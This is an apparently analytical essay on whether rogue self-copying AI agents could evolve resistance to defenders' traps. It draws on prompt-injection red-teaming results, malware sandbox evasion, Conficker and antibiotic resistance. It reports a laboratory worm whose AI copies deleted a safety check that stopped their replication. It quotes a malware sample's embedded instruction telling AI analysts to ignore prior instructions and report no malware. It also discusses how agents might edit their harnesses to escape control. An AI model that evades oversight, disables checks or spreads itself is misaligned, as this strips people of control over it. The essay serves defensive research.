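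*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys built for agents that resist injection. Pasquini and Ateniese, who both worked on the paper, also helped create Mantis. The decoys are fake services that offer something an intruder wants, such as credentials, but first require some ordinary-looking steps, such as writing a short record of a proposed change. The agent completes the steps to reach its own goal, and its wording reveals which model it runs on. The method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

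This could help defenders practise in private, because a defender who knows which model an agent runs on can practise on that model. It also shows that an agent that follows no planted orders can still act on a false belief about where it is.

Tracebit's October tests also showed no sign that the resistance of Anthropic's Opus to injected instructions helped it much against deception. Anthropic's models are among the hardest to control with injected instructions and GLM is among the easiest, yet the deceptions hindered Opus and GLM about equally, though the samples were small.

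Some attacks combine an order with a false fact. GPT-Red practised in simulation against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It forged details to make its message look like it came from an administrator, and got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents. The agent was right to obey administrators, but it misidentified the sender. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon beat weaker red-teaming models partly because it could make the planted action look like a step that the user's task required. A rule about which orders to follow works only if the agent knows who is giving the order and what its task involves, and defenders can plant false information about both.

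### Whether greater capability brings general resistance

A more capable model could plausibly resist tricks it has never seen. It might keep better track of its task and notice when a planted file does not fit with the rest of a network. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent on the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason before it acts also seems to help. The replayed attacks worked on Kimi K2 30 per cent of the time with reasoning switched on and 35 per cent with it off. In Tracebit's October tests, OpenAI's Astra was one of the most capable attackers and by far the hardest to stop.

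Models that resist difficult attacks also seem to resist easier ones. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in the contest, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A model that withstands the best attacks may not need separate training against each simpler one.

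But across all the models in the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, and with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30 per cent of the time even if no link existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test, yet 8.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

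The newer results from Google support them. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on the hacking benchmark, but after 150 tries it had resisted manipulation in 1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for Flash. An agent can evidently be good at breaking into computers and still be very easy to manipulate. Comparisons between models from the same company are less informative, because a company may put more work into protecting its best model.

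More capable models also write more effective injections. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks in 70 per cent of scenarios after 150 tries when the red-teaming agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 31 per cent when they ran on Argon. If rogue agents and the models defenders use to write traps both improve, the agents could become more resistant to today's traps without becoming more resistant to the ones defenders will be using by then.

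The evidence suggests that resistance to injected instructions comes more from training than from capability. It leans towards capability for resistance to false facts, mainly because of Astra, but that evidence comes from a handful of small tests.

### Resistance that comes with the model

Rogue agents could become harder to manipulate by running on newer models. Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving resistance to injection, and a single release can raise it substantially. After 150 tries by Argon, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 31 per cent. An agent that switched from the first to the second would gain that resistance immediately, without meeting a trap or losing a copy. Training against injection should also carry over to criminal work, because it teaches a model to finish its assigned task regardless of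 any planted instructions.

So any resistance from legitimate development would come before resistance from defenders' traps. No established population of rogue agents exists for traps to act on, and the first one would start with whatever resistance its model's developer had given it.

At present, rogue agents might have very little resistance. The most resistant models in these tests have closed weights, so an agent would have to steal the weights or use the model through a provider that could cut it off. Open-weight models would be the easiest for a population of agents to run, but the three that Kurakin and colleagues tested resisted almost none of the attacks. Those three may also be too large for most machines that agents could take over, and the study did not test the much smaller models that would fit.

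Stealing a model's weights would not give a rogue agent all of the developer's protection either. In Anthropic's tests of models that control a web browser, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 per cent with added safeguards. For Opus 5, The Space Lab reports 3.7 per cent for the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with the safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Those safeguards include separate software that checks risky actions before the model takes them, and a rogue agent would need to copy or rebuild that software.

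Open-weight models may catch up, since their developers' customers want protection from prompt injection too. Those developers will have to produce their own attacks to train on, because OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and most other teams that build strong red-teaming models don't release theirs. MetaSecAlign's collapse from 2 to 96 per cent suggests that training on published attacks won't be enough.

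If rogue agents started to escape more traps, defenders could check whether the agents had learned from the traps. They would run the same traps on an ordinary copy of the model the agents use, with a similar harness but none of the agents' notes or edits. If the ordinary copy escaped just as often, the resistance would have come from the model's developer.

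## What does the history of malware that evades analysis show?

Writers of ordinary malware have been adapting since at least 2008 to the machines on which security companies study suspect programs. These machines are a kind of trap, and no population of rogue AI agents has had the chance to adapt to traps.

These companies receive too many new programs to examine each one by hand. According to *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), automated analysis was a response to that growing volume. It usually relies on a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a program for a few minutes and records what the program does. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, simulated computers running on a real one, because a company can run many of them at once on the same hardware. To study a program more closely, an analyst may use a debugger, a tool for pausing the program and inspecting it step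 by step.

A simulated or closely watched computer differs slightly from an ordinary one. Its hardware may be unusual, it may run slowly, or it may lack the files that build up on a machine somebody uses. Malware authors began writing programs that check for these differences and do nothing harmful if they find one, so that the sandbox records a harmless program. Analysts responded by feeding false answers to those checks. As with a decoy and an intruder, the outcome depends on whether the program mistakes a fake machine for a real one.

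### How common the checks became

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues conducted the largest study of these checks, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021). They built Pepper, a tool that recognises 53 published techniques and gives false answers to the checks that would otherwise expose it. For example, if a program pauses for a long time to outlast the analysis, Pepper shortens the pause and moves the program's clock forward.

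The team ran 183,340 Windows programs through Pepper, including 20,000 malicious ones from each year between 2016 and 2020. The percentages below are shares of the programs that started. They leave out four of the 53 techniques because the team found that programs mostly use those four for ordinary purposes.

| Programs | Number that started | Used at least one evasive technique |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
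| Malware from 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Malware from 697 families, winter 2020–21 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware used in targeted attacks | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

The yearly share rose by about 8 percentage points, all of it after 2018. *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) covered a longer period. It found a "slight increase (12%)" in evasive programs among 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019, but large changes in the techniques used.

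Older studies disagree too much to show whether the trend goes back further. Maffia and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 40 per cent of 6,900 malicious programs behaved less maliciously under observation. A 2009 study found checks for one particular sandbox in only 0.03 per cent of 901,294 samples. The studies counted different things, but the 2008 result is hard to reconcile with a steady rise from near zero.

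After at least 12 years of this contest, most of the malware from 2020 used none of the 49 techniques that the team counted as evasive. The true share of evasive programs could be higher, because Pepper can't detect undocumented techniques and the yearly samples contain only programs that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, which excludes any malware that most of them missed. But malware from targeted attacks used the known techniques no more often than other malware did, even though its developers often have more skill and money than ordinary criminals.

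Most evasive programs also had little protection, typically a single technique. Pepper's false answers seem to have worked on nearly all of them. In the 2020 sample, 40.4 per cent of programs were evasive, and 40.3 per cent were evasive and remained active during the analysis. This resistance is narrow because a program that checks for one known sign of analysis is safe only from machines that show that sign, and an analyst can defeat the program by hiding it.

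### Honeypots that nobody updates

Honeypots can also be recognizable, and their owners have often been slow to respond. When someone publishes a sign that identifies a honeypot program, its developer can remove the sign in an update. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the sign still identifies honeypots whose owners don't install the update.

Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, scanned 78 per cent of IPv4 internet addresses and identified 7,605 honeypots running nine different programs. An online honeypot detector, designed mainly for industrial equipment, had classed all of them as real systems.

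Vetterl and Clayton could also estimate the age of the software on the 2,779 honeypots that imitated a remote login service, and found that 27 per cent of these had not been updated for more than 31 months. Cordeiro and colleagues mistakenly report this figure as covering all 7,605 honeypots.

The neglected honeypots all ran Kippo, a program that had not been developed since 2015 and whose author was recommending a successor called Cowrie. Of the 758 Kippo honeypots, 546 still showed a sign that someone had published 44 months earlier, in May 2014. That was down from 695 in a scan a few months before, but the number of newer Kippo honeypots barely changed, from 211 to 212. Owners who dealt with the problem therefore seem to have switched off or replaced their honeypots instead of updating them.

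Vetterl and Clayton's own method was harder to counter. The honeypots handled connections with ready-made software that differed from the real services in thousands of small ways, so removing one difference would leave the rest. They argued that the only lasting solution was to build honeypots from the same code as the services they imitate. They told Cowrie's developer about the problem in March 2017, and by June 2018 Cowrie's developers had fixed one of the issues.

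Some developers had a reasonable excuse. The company behind one honeypot accepted that the findings were vulnerabilities, but said it had designed the honeypot to catch Mirai, malware that took over household devices. It said the honeypot still caught Mirai, which did not check for honeypots. A honeypot that an expert can identify almost instantly is therefore still useful against attackers that don't check for honeypots.

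### Conficker, move by move

The developers of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, responded to defenders much faster. Here the defenders were trying to cut the developers off from the infected computers.

Each computer infected with the worm generated a daily list of 250 domain names (such as example.com) and tried to contact them. The worm's creators could generate the same list, register one of the names and leave an update there. Once researchers had worked out how the list was made, defenders could register the names first and direct them to sinkholes, a kind of decoy server that recorded which computers contacted it. But defenders could not use the sinkholes to send the worm commands, because it rejected any update that its creators had not digitally signed.

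Researchers gave the later versions of Conficker conflicting names. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) uses C for a version that began to spread on 4 March 2009, which others called D. The dates below come from that paper and from *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

| Date | Conficker's authors | Defenders |
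|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2008 | Version A appears, with names under five endings, such as .com | |
| By late December | Version B is in use, with names under eight endings | |
| By 28 January 2009 | | Support Intelligence, a security company, registers 500 names a day and asks ICANN for financial help |
| 3 February | | Companies that manage the affected endings agree to block the names |
| 12 February | | Microsoft announces the joint effort and offers a $250,000 reward |
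| 20 February | Microsoft receives reports of a modified version | |
| 4 March | Version C begins to spread, with 50,000 names a day under 110 endings and a way for infected computers to update each other | |
| 6 March | | Researchers find version C on a honeypot that version B had infected |
| 1 April | Version C starts using its new list | A much larger group of registries blocks names |

Version C began to spread 20 days after Microsoft's announcement and 29 days after the private agreement to block the names. The malware's developers may have noticed earlier that they were losing names, because Support Intelligence was already registering them in January. Their response therefore took about three weeks if the announcement prompted it, and at least five weeks if the January registrations did. The version reported on 20 February might have been a quicker response, but Porras and colleagues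 describe it as a much smaller change.

The defenders then had 26 days to prepare, because the malware's authors had left the start date of 1 April in the code. ICANN staff sent each national registry a list of the names to block, though some refused to act without a court order. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that defenders were still blocking or registering 50,000 names a day in November 2009, with the help of 110 registries and more than 300 member organisations. The malware's authors had needed only a small change to the program to lengthen its list of names. Piscitello concluded that blocking names "does not scale".

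But the longer list also had a disadvantage for the authors. Each computer running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, once a day, so it had about a 1 per cent chance of trying any particular name. Under version B, a single unblocked name could have reached almost every infected computer that was online within hours. Under version C, it would reach about 1 per cent of them that day. If the authors had obtained one new name every day for a month, the share they reached would have been:

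1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

The new channel between infected computers could make up for some of this loss, because one updated computer could pass the update to others.

The defenders never blocked every domain name. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) says that the operators registered some before the defenders did, and Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that nearly a million computers updated from the old version to the new one. ICANN's presentation *Conficker Summary and Review*, which shares its title with Piscitello's report, records that a further version became active on infected computers on 1 April. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the defenders' own review said their biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the infected computers, and their biggest failure was not being able to clean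 them.

### Who did the adapting

The Conficker worm changed because people rewrote it. Porras and colleagues estimate that version C left as little as 15 per cent of version B's code untouched, which is far too large a change to have come from copying errors. They also found evidence that the worm's developers followed security research closely. Version B used MD-6, a method for verifying files that its inventors had published only weeks before. A programming flaw in MD-6 became public on 19 February, and thirteen days later version C included the inventors' correction.

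Conficker therefore fits the pattern expected of deliberate redesign. The improvement arrived on a specific date in a new version, and every computer that received that version had the improvement, whether or not defenders had ever blocked one of its calls. Computers that missed the update kept generating the old list. Failed calls did not change their behavior, and no variant that happened to work better spread among them.

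Other malware authors often copy or buy their evasive features. Maffia and colleagues note that researchers publish new evasive techniques so that defenders can prepare, and that malware authors then copy them. Some authors also run their programs through a protector, commercial software that game companies use to prevent piracy. Evasive programs with a known protector used an average of 4.1 techniques, almost twice as many as other evasive programs. An author who buys a protector gets features that its developers designed, even if no sandbox has ever exposed the author's own malware.

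Protection against analysis could be optional in many malware families, which are groups of programs that share code. Maffia and colleagues found evasive programs in 472 of 697 families, but every program was evasive in only 33 of those 472. In about half of the 472, all the evasive programs shared at least one technique, as we would expect if they had inherited or copied it from the same source.

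This mixture makes selection possible. If security companies quickly expose an unprotected family, its authors may abandon it, while a better-protected family stays in use and its authors release more versions. Such selection could have contributed to the rise from 32 to 40 per cent. But Maffia and colleagues didn't follow families over time to see which lasted, and they limited each family to 5 per cent of a year's sample, so their figures can't be used to distinguish selection from authors' decisions. Selection usually can't act within a single version, because most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich point out.

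### The price of caution

Malware that avoids analysis machines also spares any real computers that resemble them. This loss of targets seems to have grown large enough to change how malware authors behave. Over the five years that Maffia and colleagues studied, checks for virtual machines became less common. One such check was the most common evasion technique in 2016 and 2017, fell to eighth place in 2018 and was out of the top 20 by 2020. The researchers attribute the decline to businesses having moved much of their work onto virtual machines, which meant that malware avoiding these machines would miss valuable targets.

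Checks for debuggers became more common over the same period. By the end, about four times as many evasive programs checked for a debugger as for a virtual machine. Few people run a debugger on a computer that a criminal would want to infect, so avoiding debuggers loses the criminal almost no targets. This explanation fits both trends, but the study did not test it directly.

Attackers who check for honeypots must decide how many real targets to give up. Vetterl and Clayton expect a real attacker to accept more false alarms than they did, to be sure of avoiding honeypots. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how common honeypots are. In Vetterl and Clayton's second scan, about 20.6 million machines responded on the remote login port, and 2,779 of them, or roughly one in 7,400, were honeypots.

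Suppose a check identifies every honeypot but also rejects 1 per cent of real machines by mistake. If d is the share of machines that are honeypots, the number of real machines lost for each honeypot avoided is:

0.01 × (1 − d) / d

If one machine in 7,400 is a honeypot, an attacker who checks for honeypots gives up about 74 real machines for each honeypot avoided. An attacker who wants to infect as many devices as possible would usually do better not to check, which could be why Mirai had no such check.

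Honeypots are much more common among industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. In a census of about 150,000 such systems on the internet, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, an estimated one in five were honeypots or otherwise anomalous. If all of these were honeypots, an attacker using the same check would wrongly avoid one real machine for every 25 honeypots avoided. Attackers therefore have a much stronger reason to check for honeypots among these systems.

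An attacker's behavior also depends on what it would lose to a honeypot. Bridges and colleagues note that someone with a valuable secret technique has reason to make sure a machine is real before using the technique on it, and may try less valuable, well-known attacks first. These precautions slow the attacker down even when no honeypot is present. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers. Those who knew that deception was possible made less progress and worked harder, even when they could not reliably tell which machines were decoys. In Cordeiro and colleagues' own study, warnings about decoys also made AI attackers more hesitant.

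Defenders can use this caution against the attacker by making real computers look like analysis machines. The idea dates to at least 2008. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) tests it by changing the information Windows returns to programs, so that malware finds signs of a sandbox and doesn't carry out its attack. Tracebit's fake security report, which labelled real targets as decoys, exploited the same kind of caution in AI agents.

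False signs can also affect legitimate software. In Maffia and colleagues' study, 8.4 per cent of harmless programs used at least one of the techniques, even without the four that the team had excluded. A program might check how much memory a computer has to decide how much it can use, and a false figure could make it run badly. The protection also ends if malware authors remove the check for these signs, although their malware would then be easier to study in a sandbox.

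### Messages for AI analysts

Security companies now also use language models to read suspect programs, and at least one malware author has tried to manipulate them. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a Windows program that contained an instruction for any AI examining it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did not obey in Check Point's tests. The program appeared to be an unfinished prototype, so it is evidence only that someone had the idea.

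This is prompt injection with the roles reversed, since the criminal plants the text and the defender's AI reads it. If such attacks become common, AI companies will have another reason to train their models against injection, and rogue agents running on those models would benefit from that training.

### Agents that could rewrite themselves

Defenders against Conficker benefited from the worm's inability to change itself. An old version could not detect that defenders had blocked its domain names and then find another way to contact its operators. An AI agent that can edit its own harness might do both. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built has already done something similar on a small scale: its copies found and deleted a safety check that stopped the copies they made from starting. Cutting agents off from their operators would therefore be less effective if the agents could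 make their own repairs.

But an isolated agent would know less than Conficker's developers did. They could look up who had registered the missing domain names, read Microsoft's announcement and follow research on their worm. An agent on a stolen computer might know only that a call had failed. If it had internet access, it could search for the reason, but defenders might have written some of the pages for it to find.

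Conficker's developers also built in one form of resistance to manipulation before any encounter with defenders. They included digital signatures from the beginning because they foresaw that someone else might try to take over the infected computers. Capable agents, or the people who build them, could anticipate manipulation in the same way. The security literature already describes most of the traps in use, and defenders can't take back what they have published.

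Caution should make AI agents miss real targets too, to the extent that those targets resemble traps. An intruder that avoids virtual machines will miss the businesses that use them, whether a person or an AI made the rule. Agents might miss fewer, however, because they can consider several clues together instead of relying on one. The models in Cordeiro and colleagues' study spotted nearly all the decoys with hardly any false alarms once their prompt explained the signs, but those decoys differed from real services in known ways. If decoys and real services had shared the same signs, as sandboxes and business servers did once both ran on virtual machines, the models would have had to risk attacking more decoys or give up more real targets.

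## What does antibiotic resistance show, and where does the comparison fail?

Malware became evasive mainly because people rewrote it. Antibiotic resistance in bacteria is the best-known example of resistance that nobody designs, and Müller and colleagues cited it when they warned about attempts to control evolvable AI.

Until the 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether selection made bacteria resistant. The experiment that did most to settle the question used viruses rather than antibiotics. A similar experiment could help distinguish selection from learning in AI agents.

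### Selection or induced change

A virus that attacks bacteria can turn a cloudy culture clear within hours by killing nearly every cell. The culture often becomes cloudy again as a few resistant survivors multiply. Some biologists thought contact with the virus had made these cells resistant. Others thought the cells had mutated beforehand and the virus had only killed the rest. Testing a survivor's offspring could not show which view was right, because the offspring would be resistant either way.

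In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) compared many separate cultures. They grew each one from a small number of bacteria, added the virus only at the end, and counted the resistant cells.

If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving, whether or not its relatives survive. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. With a mean of 29 survivors, nearly every culture would have between 18 and 40.

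If the mutations come earlier, their timing strongly affects the number of survivors. A mutation leaves 1,024 resistant cells if it happens ten doublings before the end, but only 4 if it happens two doublings before. Most cultures would have few resistant cells or none, and an occasional culture would have hundreds. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player bets but sometimes pays a jackpot. The variance across cultures would be far larger than the mean.

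| Where the bacteria came from | Number counted | Mean resistant cells | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from a single culture | 10 | 16.7 | 15 |
| Separate cultures, smaller series | 12 | 30 | 6,620 |
| Separate cultures, larger series | 87 | 28.6 | 6,431 |

The samples taken from a single culture to check the method varied only as much as chance would predict. The separate cultures varied hundreds of times more. In the series of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant cells, 17 had one, and 4 had more than 200. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, even one culture with no survivors would have been almost impossible.

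Luria and Delbrück concluded that these bacteria had become resistant independently of the virus, but did not claim this of all bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that the strain happened to lack a working CRISPR system, which about half of bacteria are thought to have. CRISPR, the closest thing in bacteria to learning from an attack, lets a cell store a fragment of a virus's DNA, use it to recognise that virus later, and pass it on to its descendants.

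The original data don't rule out a mixture of earlier mutation and induced resistance either. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, reanalysed the two largest series. In one, induced resistance alone was overwhelmingly improbable, but earlier mutation alone was only two to three times as probable as a combination of both. In the other, the series of 87 cultures, no explanation fitted well because too many cultures had very high counts. A large variance therefore shows that some, but not necessarily all, of the resistance arose before exposure.

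### The same test on AI agents

Researchers could run this test in a contained laboratory. They might start 100 isolated groups from one agent each, let every group double ten times without meeting a trap, then expose all the agents to the same decoy. If each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, whether by luck or by working out the trap on the spot, each group of 1,024 would have about ten survivors on average, and nearly all the groups would have between 4 and 17.

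Now suppose that one agent changed its harness after the third doubling, when its group had eight members, and that the change happened to protect it. By the end, 128 agents in that group would carry the change. A few groups with more than 100 survivors, among many with about ten, would suggest that the survivors had inherited protective changes made before the trap.

But communication could produce the same pattern. If one agent recognised the decoy and warned its group, hundreds in that group might escape while nearly every agent in the next group was caught. Luria and Delbrück inferred from their jackpots that the survivors had something in common, and shared ancestry was the simplest explanation. Surviving agents might instead have received the same warning. To distinguish inheritance from communication, researchers would have to block messages within each group or check whether the survivors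 shared an ancestor or a warning.

Researchers could also check the agents' files for protective changes before setting the trap. Counting survivors would be more useful to defenders who could not inspect the agents and knew only how many had escaped on each of several networks. These defenders would first need to repeat the trap within one network to learn how much the results varied by chance, much as Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from one culture.

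### The chance that resistance already exists

Luria and Delbrück's analysis also gives the chance that a population contains a resistant cell before any treatment begins. If the population has grown to N cells, and each has a chance μ of acquiring the mutation, the expected number of mutations is about Nμ. The chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−Nμ)

A third of the 87 cultures had no resistant cells, which implies an average of about 1.1 resistance mutations per culture (Nμ). Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 200 million bacteria.

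With a billion cells (N = 10⁹) and a mutation chance of one in 100 million (μ = 10⁻⁸), Nμ is 10 and the chance that a resistant cell already exists is 99.995 per cent. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, which models infections of 10 billion cells, also notes that resistant mutants are likely to exist before treatment unless mutation is very rare. At the lowest mutation rate in that model, one in 100 billion, the formula gives a chance of about 10 per cent.

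Doctors combine drugs partly because resistance to two at once is much rarer than resistance to one. If each resistance needs its own mutation and the two are independent, the chance that a given cell has both is 10⁻¹⁶. At that rate, we would expect one such cell in every ten million infections of a billion cells each.

The true risk is higher, because a cell with the first mutation multiplies, and each of its descendants may acquire the second. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* models this for two standard drugs. It estimates the chance that a doubly resistant cell arises before treatment at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 20,000, or about ten times lower if some mutants die before dividing. Those figures depend on how tuberculosis grows, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10⁻⁷.

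For AI agents, μ would be the chance that a copy acquires a heritable change that happens to defeat a particular trap. Nobody has measured it. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built averaged about 20 working copies. A population of that size would have an even chance of containing a resistant variant only if about one copy in 29 acquired such a change, whereas in a population of a million, one in 1.4 million would be enough.

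A defence must also be closer to perfect when the population is larger. A drug that kills 99.9 per cent of a billion bacteria leaves a million alive. A trap that stops 99.9 per cent of 1,000 agents leaves one on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of leaving none.

### Resistance in steps

Bacteria usually need several mutations to survive very high doses of an antibiotic. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filmed *E. coli* evolving this resistance on a plate of black jelly 120 centimetres long and 60 wide (*Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, 2016). They put the bacteria in drug-free bands at the ends. Successive bands towards the middle contained 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the amount of the antibiotic trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing.

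The bacteria spread to the edge of the first band with the drug and stopped. Eventually a mutant crossed the boundary, and its descendants fanned out until they reached a dose that stopped them. The bacteria covered the band with the highest dose after 10 days. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days to reach a dose 20,000 times the one that usually stops them. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with a third drug, in which bacteria reached the highest dose within 9 days.

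When Baym and colleagues put the highest dose right next to the drug-free area, the bacteria never adapted to it. They could adapt when a band with a moderate dose lay in between, but too high a dose in that band slowed adaptation. At a moderate dose, a partly resistant mutant could multiply until it had enough descendants for one of them to acquire the next mutation.

Extra mutations did not make resistance evolve faster. Some lineages lost part of the machinery that corrects DNA copying errors and accumulated many more mutations than the others, but they reached the highest antibiotic dose at roughly the same time.

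### Borrowed genes

Bacteria can get resistance genes from other bacteria, even other species, instead of evolving them. A cell can pass a neighbour a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that may carry a working resistance gene, and the neighbour's descendants inherit it. Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad (2023), in *Steering and controlling evolution*, list gene transfer among the main routes to resistance, along with pumps that expel the drug and changes to the molecule it attacks. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* reports a later experiment on a giant plate that did not look for gene transfer, but it says that transfer plays a major role in spreading resistance in hospitals and in nature.

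Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), which discusses the paper by Müller and colleagues, compares this with what an AI system might do. The essay suggests that a language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself.

Most antibiotics in clinical use derive from substances that microbes use against each other, as Lässig and colleagues note, so some bacteria had the borrowed resistance genes long before doctors prescribed these drugs. The equivalent for rogue AI agents would be whatever resistance comes with a developer's model.

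### Costs and doses

Resistance often makes bacteria grow more slowly, so a drug favours resistant cells only if it harms susceptible ones more than resistance harms the resistant ones. Pharmacologists used to assume that drugs favoured resistant cells only within the "mutant selection window". *Need for standardization in sub-lethal antibiotics research* describes this window as the range between the dose that stops susceptible bacteria from growing and the higher dose that stops resistant ones.

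In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011) showed that the range starts much lower. They marked resistant and susceptible bacteria with different fluorescent colours and grew them together for up to 80 generations. Doses too weak to stop the susceptible bacteria from growing still slowed their growth. For example, at one-thirtieth of the tetracycline dose that stops them, susceptible bacteria grew about 15 per cent more slowly.

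| Antibiotic | Dose at which resistant bacteria began to gain, as a share of the dose that stops susceptible ones |
|---|---|
| Streptomycin | 1/4 |
| Tetracycline | 1/100 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1/10 to 1/230, depending on the mutation |

This threshold depended mainly on the fitness cost of the mutation. How much drug the mutant could withstand made little difference.

Weak doses also produced resistance in populations that had none. Gullberg and colleagues grew 20 populations of susceptible bacteria at a quarter of the streptomycin dose that stops their growth. After 400 generations, all 20 contained cells that could tolerate more than eight times the original stopping dose.

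Resistant cells' growth disadvantage can shrink over time, because compensating mutations restore some or all of their growth without removing their resistance. Baym and colleagues counted more than 50 such mutations in a single run with trimethoprim and more than 500 in a run with ciprofloxacin. As the disadvantage shrinks, even weaker doses favour the resistant cells, and susceptible cells have less of an advantage when the drug is gone. Gullberg and colleagues note that when a community uses less of an antibiotic, resistance generally declines slowly or not at all.

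The earlier comparison of Kimi and DeepSeek gave a similar threshold for traps. If resistance raises an agent's success rate by b percentage points on targets with a trap and lowers it by c points on the rest, resistant agents gain ground only if the share of targets with a trap is greater than:

c / (b + c)

For Kimi, b was 9 and c was 20, which gives a threshold of 69 per cent. If a later change to the resistant agents halved their disadvantage on clean targets, the threshold would fall to 53 per cent. If it cut the disadvantage to 2 points, the threshold would fall to 18 per cent, and even fairly sparse traps would favour resistance.

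### How the elements correspond

| Element | Bacteria | Rogue AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Hundreds of millions in a few drops of liquid | About 20 copies in an average run of the laboratory worm; no established population elsewhere |
| Source of variation | Mostly copying errors, plus imported genes | Edits to the harness, accumulated notes, retraining, a change of model |
| Inheritance | Descendants receive the cell's DNA | Copies receive whichever weights, files and notes the parent passes on |
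| Transfer between lineages | Genes pass from cell to cell | Messages, shared stores and published code |
| Dose | Concentration of the drug | Share of targets with a trap, and how often defenders shut down the agents it fools |
| Fitness cost | Usually slower growth | Missed openings, slower work, fewer machines able to run the agent |
| Compensation | A further mutation that restores growth | A further change that reduces those losses without removing the resistance |

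The comparison is weakest on dose. An antibiotic harms a cell directly, but even a network full of decoys may exert almost no selection on rogue agents if nobody responds to the decoys' alarms.

### Where the comparison fails

Bacteria steadily produce mutants through copying errors. AI agents that copied themselves exactly and changed in no other way would have a mutation rate (μ) of zero, so in this respect they should develop resistance more slowly than bacteria do.

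Bacteria also reproduce much faster than the only self-copying agents that researchers have followed for several generations. Luria and Delbrück's bacteria divided every 19 minutes in broth, which would give about 530 generations in a week. The worm went through about five in the same time. Gullberg and colleagues calculated that, where mutants are plentiful, a variant with a 1 to 10 per cent advantage needs roughly 100 to 1,000 generations to take over. At the worm's pace, even 100 generations would take nearly five months. A trap that eliminated most susceptible agents would give resistant ones a far larger advantage, so selection could take only a few generations.

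AI agents could make up for this by aiming their changes at the threat. Bacteria can mutate more under stress, as *What is mutation?* explains, but a higher mutation rate mostly produces more changes, useful or not. The worm's agents repeatedly deleted the specific safety check that was stopping their copies. If that repair had been as rare as resistance was in Luria and Delbrück's bacteria, a few dozen agents would almost certainly never have hit on it. But those agents could see that something had failed, which an agent fooled by a good decoy could not.

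A bacterium needs two unrelated chance mutations to resist two drugs, so the probability of resisting both is two small probabilities multiplied together. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that can change itself deliberately. An agent that understood two traps could protect itself against both with a single edit, so a second trap might help defenders much less than a second drug helps a patient.

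Agents may not need intermediate steps either. Baym and colleagues' bacteria could not go straight from no drug to the highest dose, but Rouxii's models went from missing nearly all the industrial decoys to spotting nearly all of them as soon as people improved their prompt.

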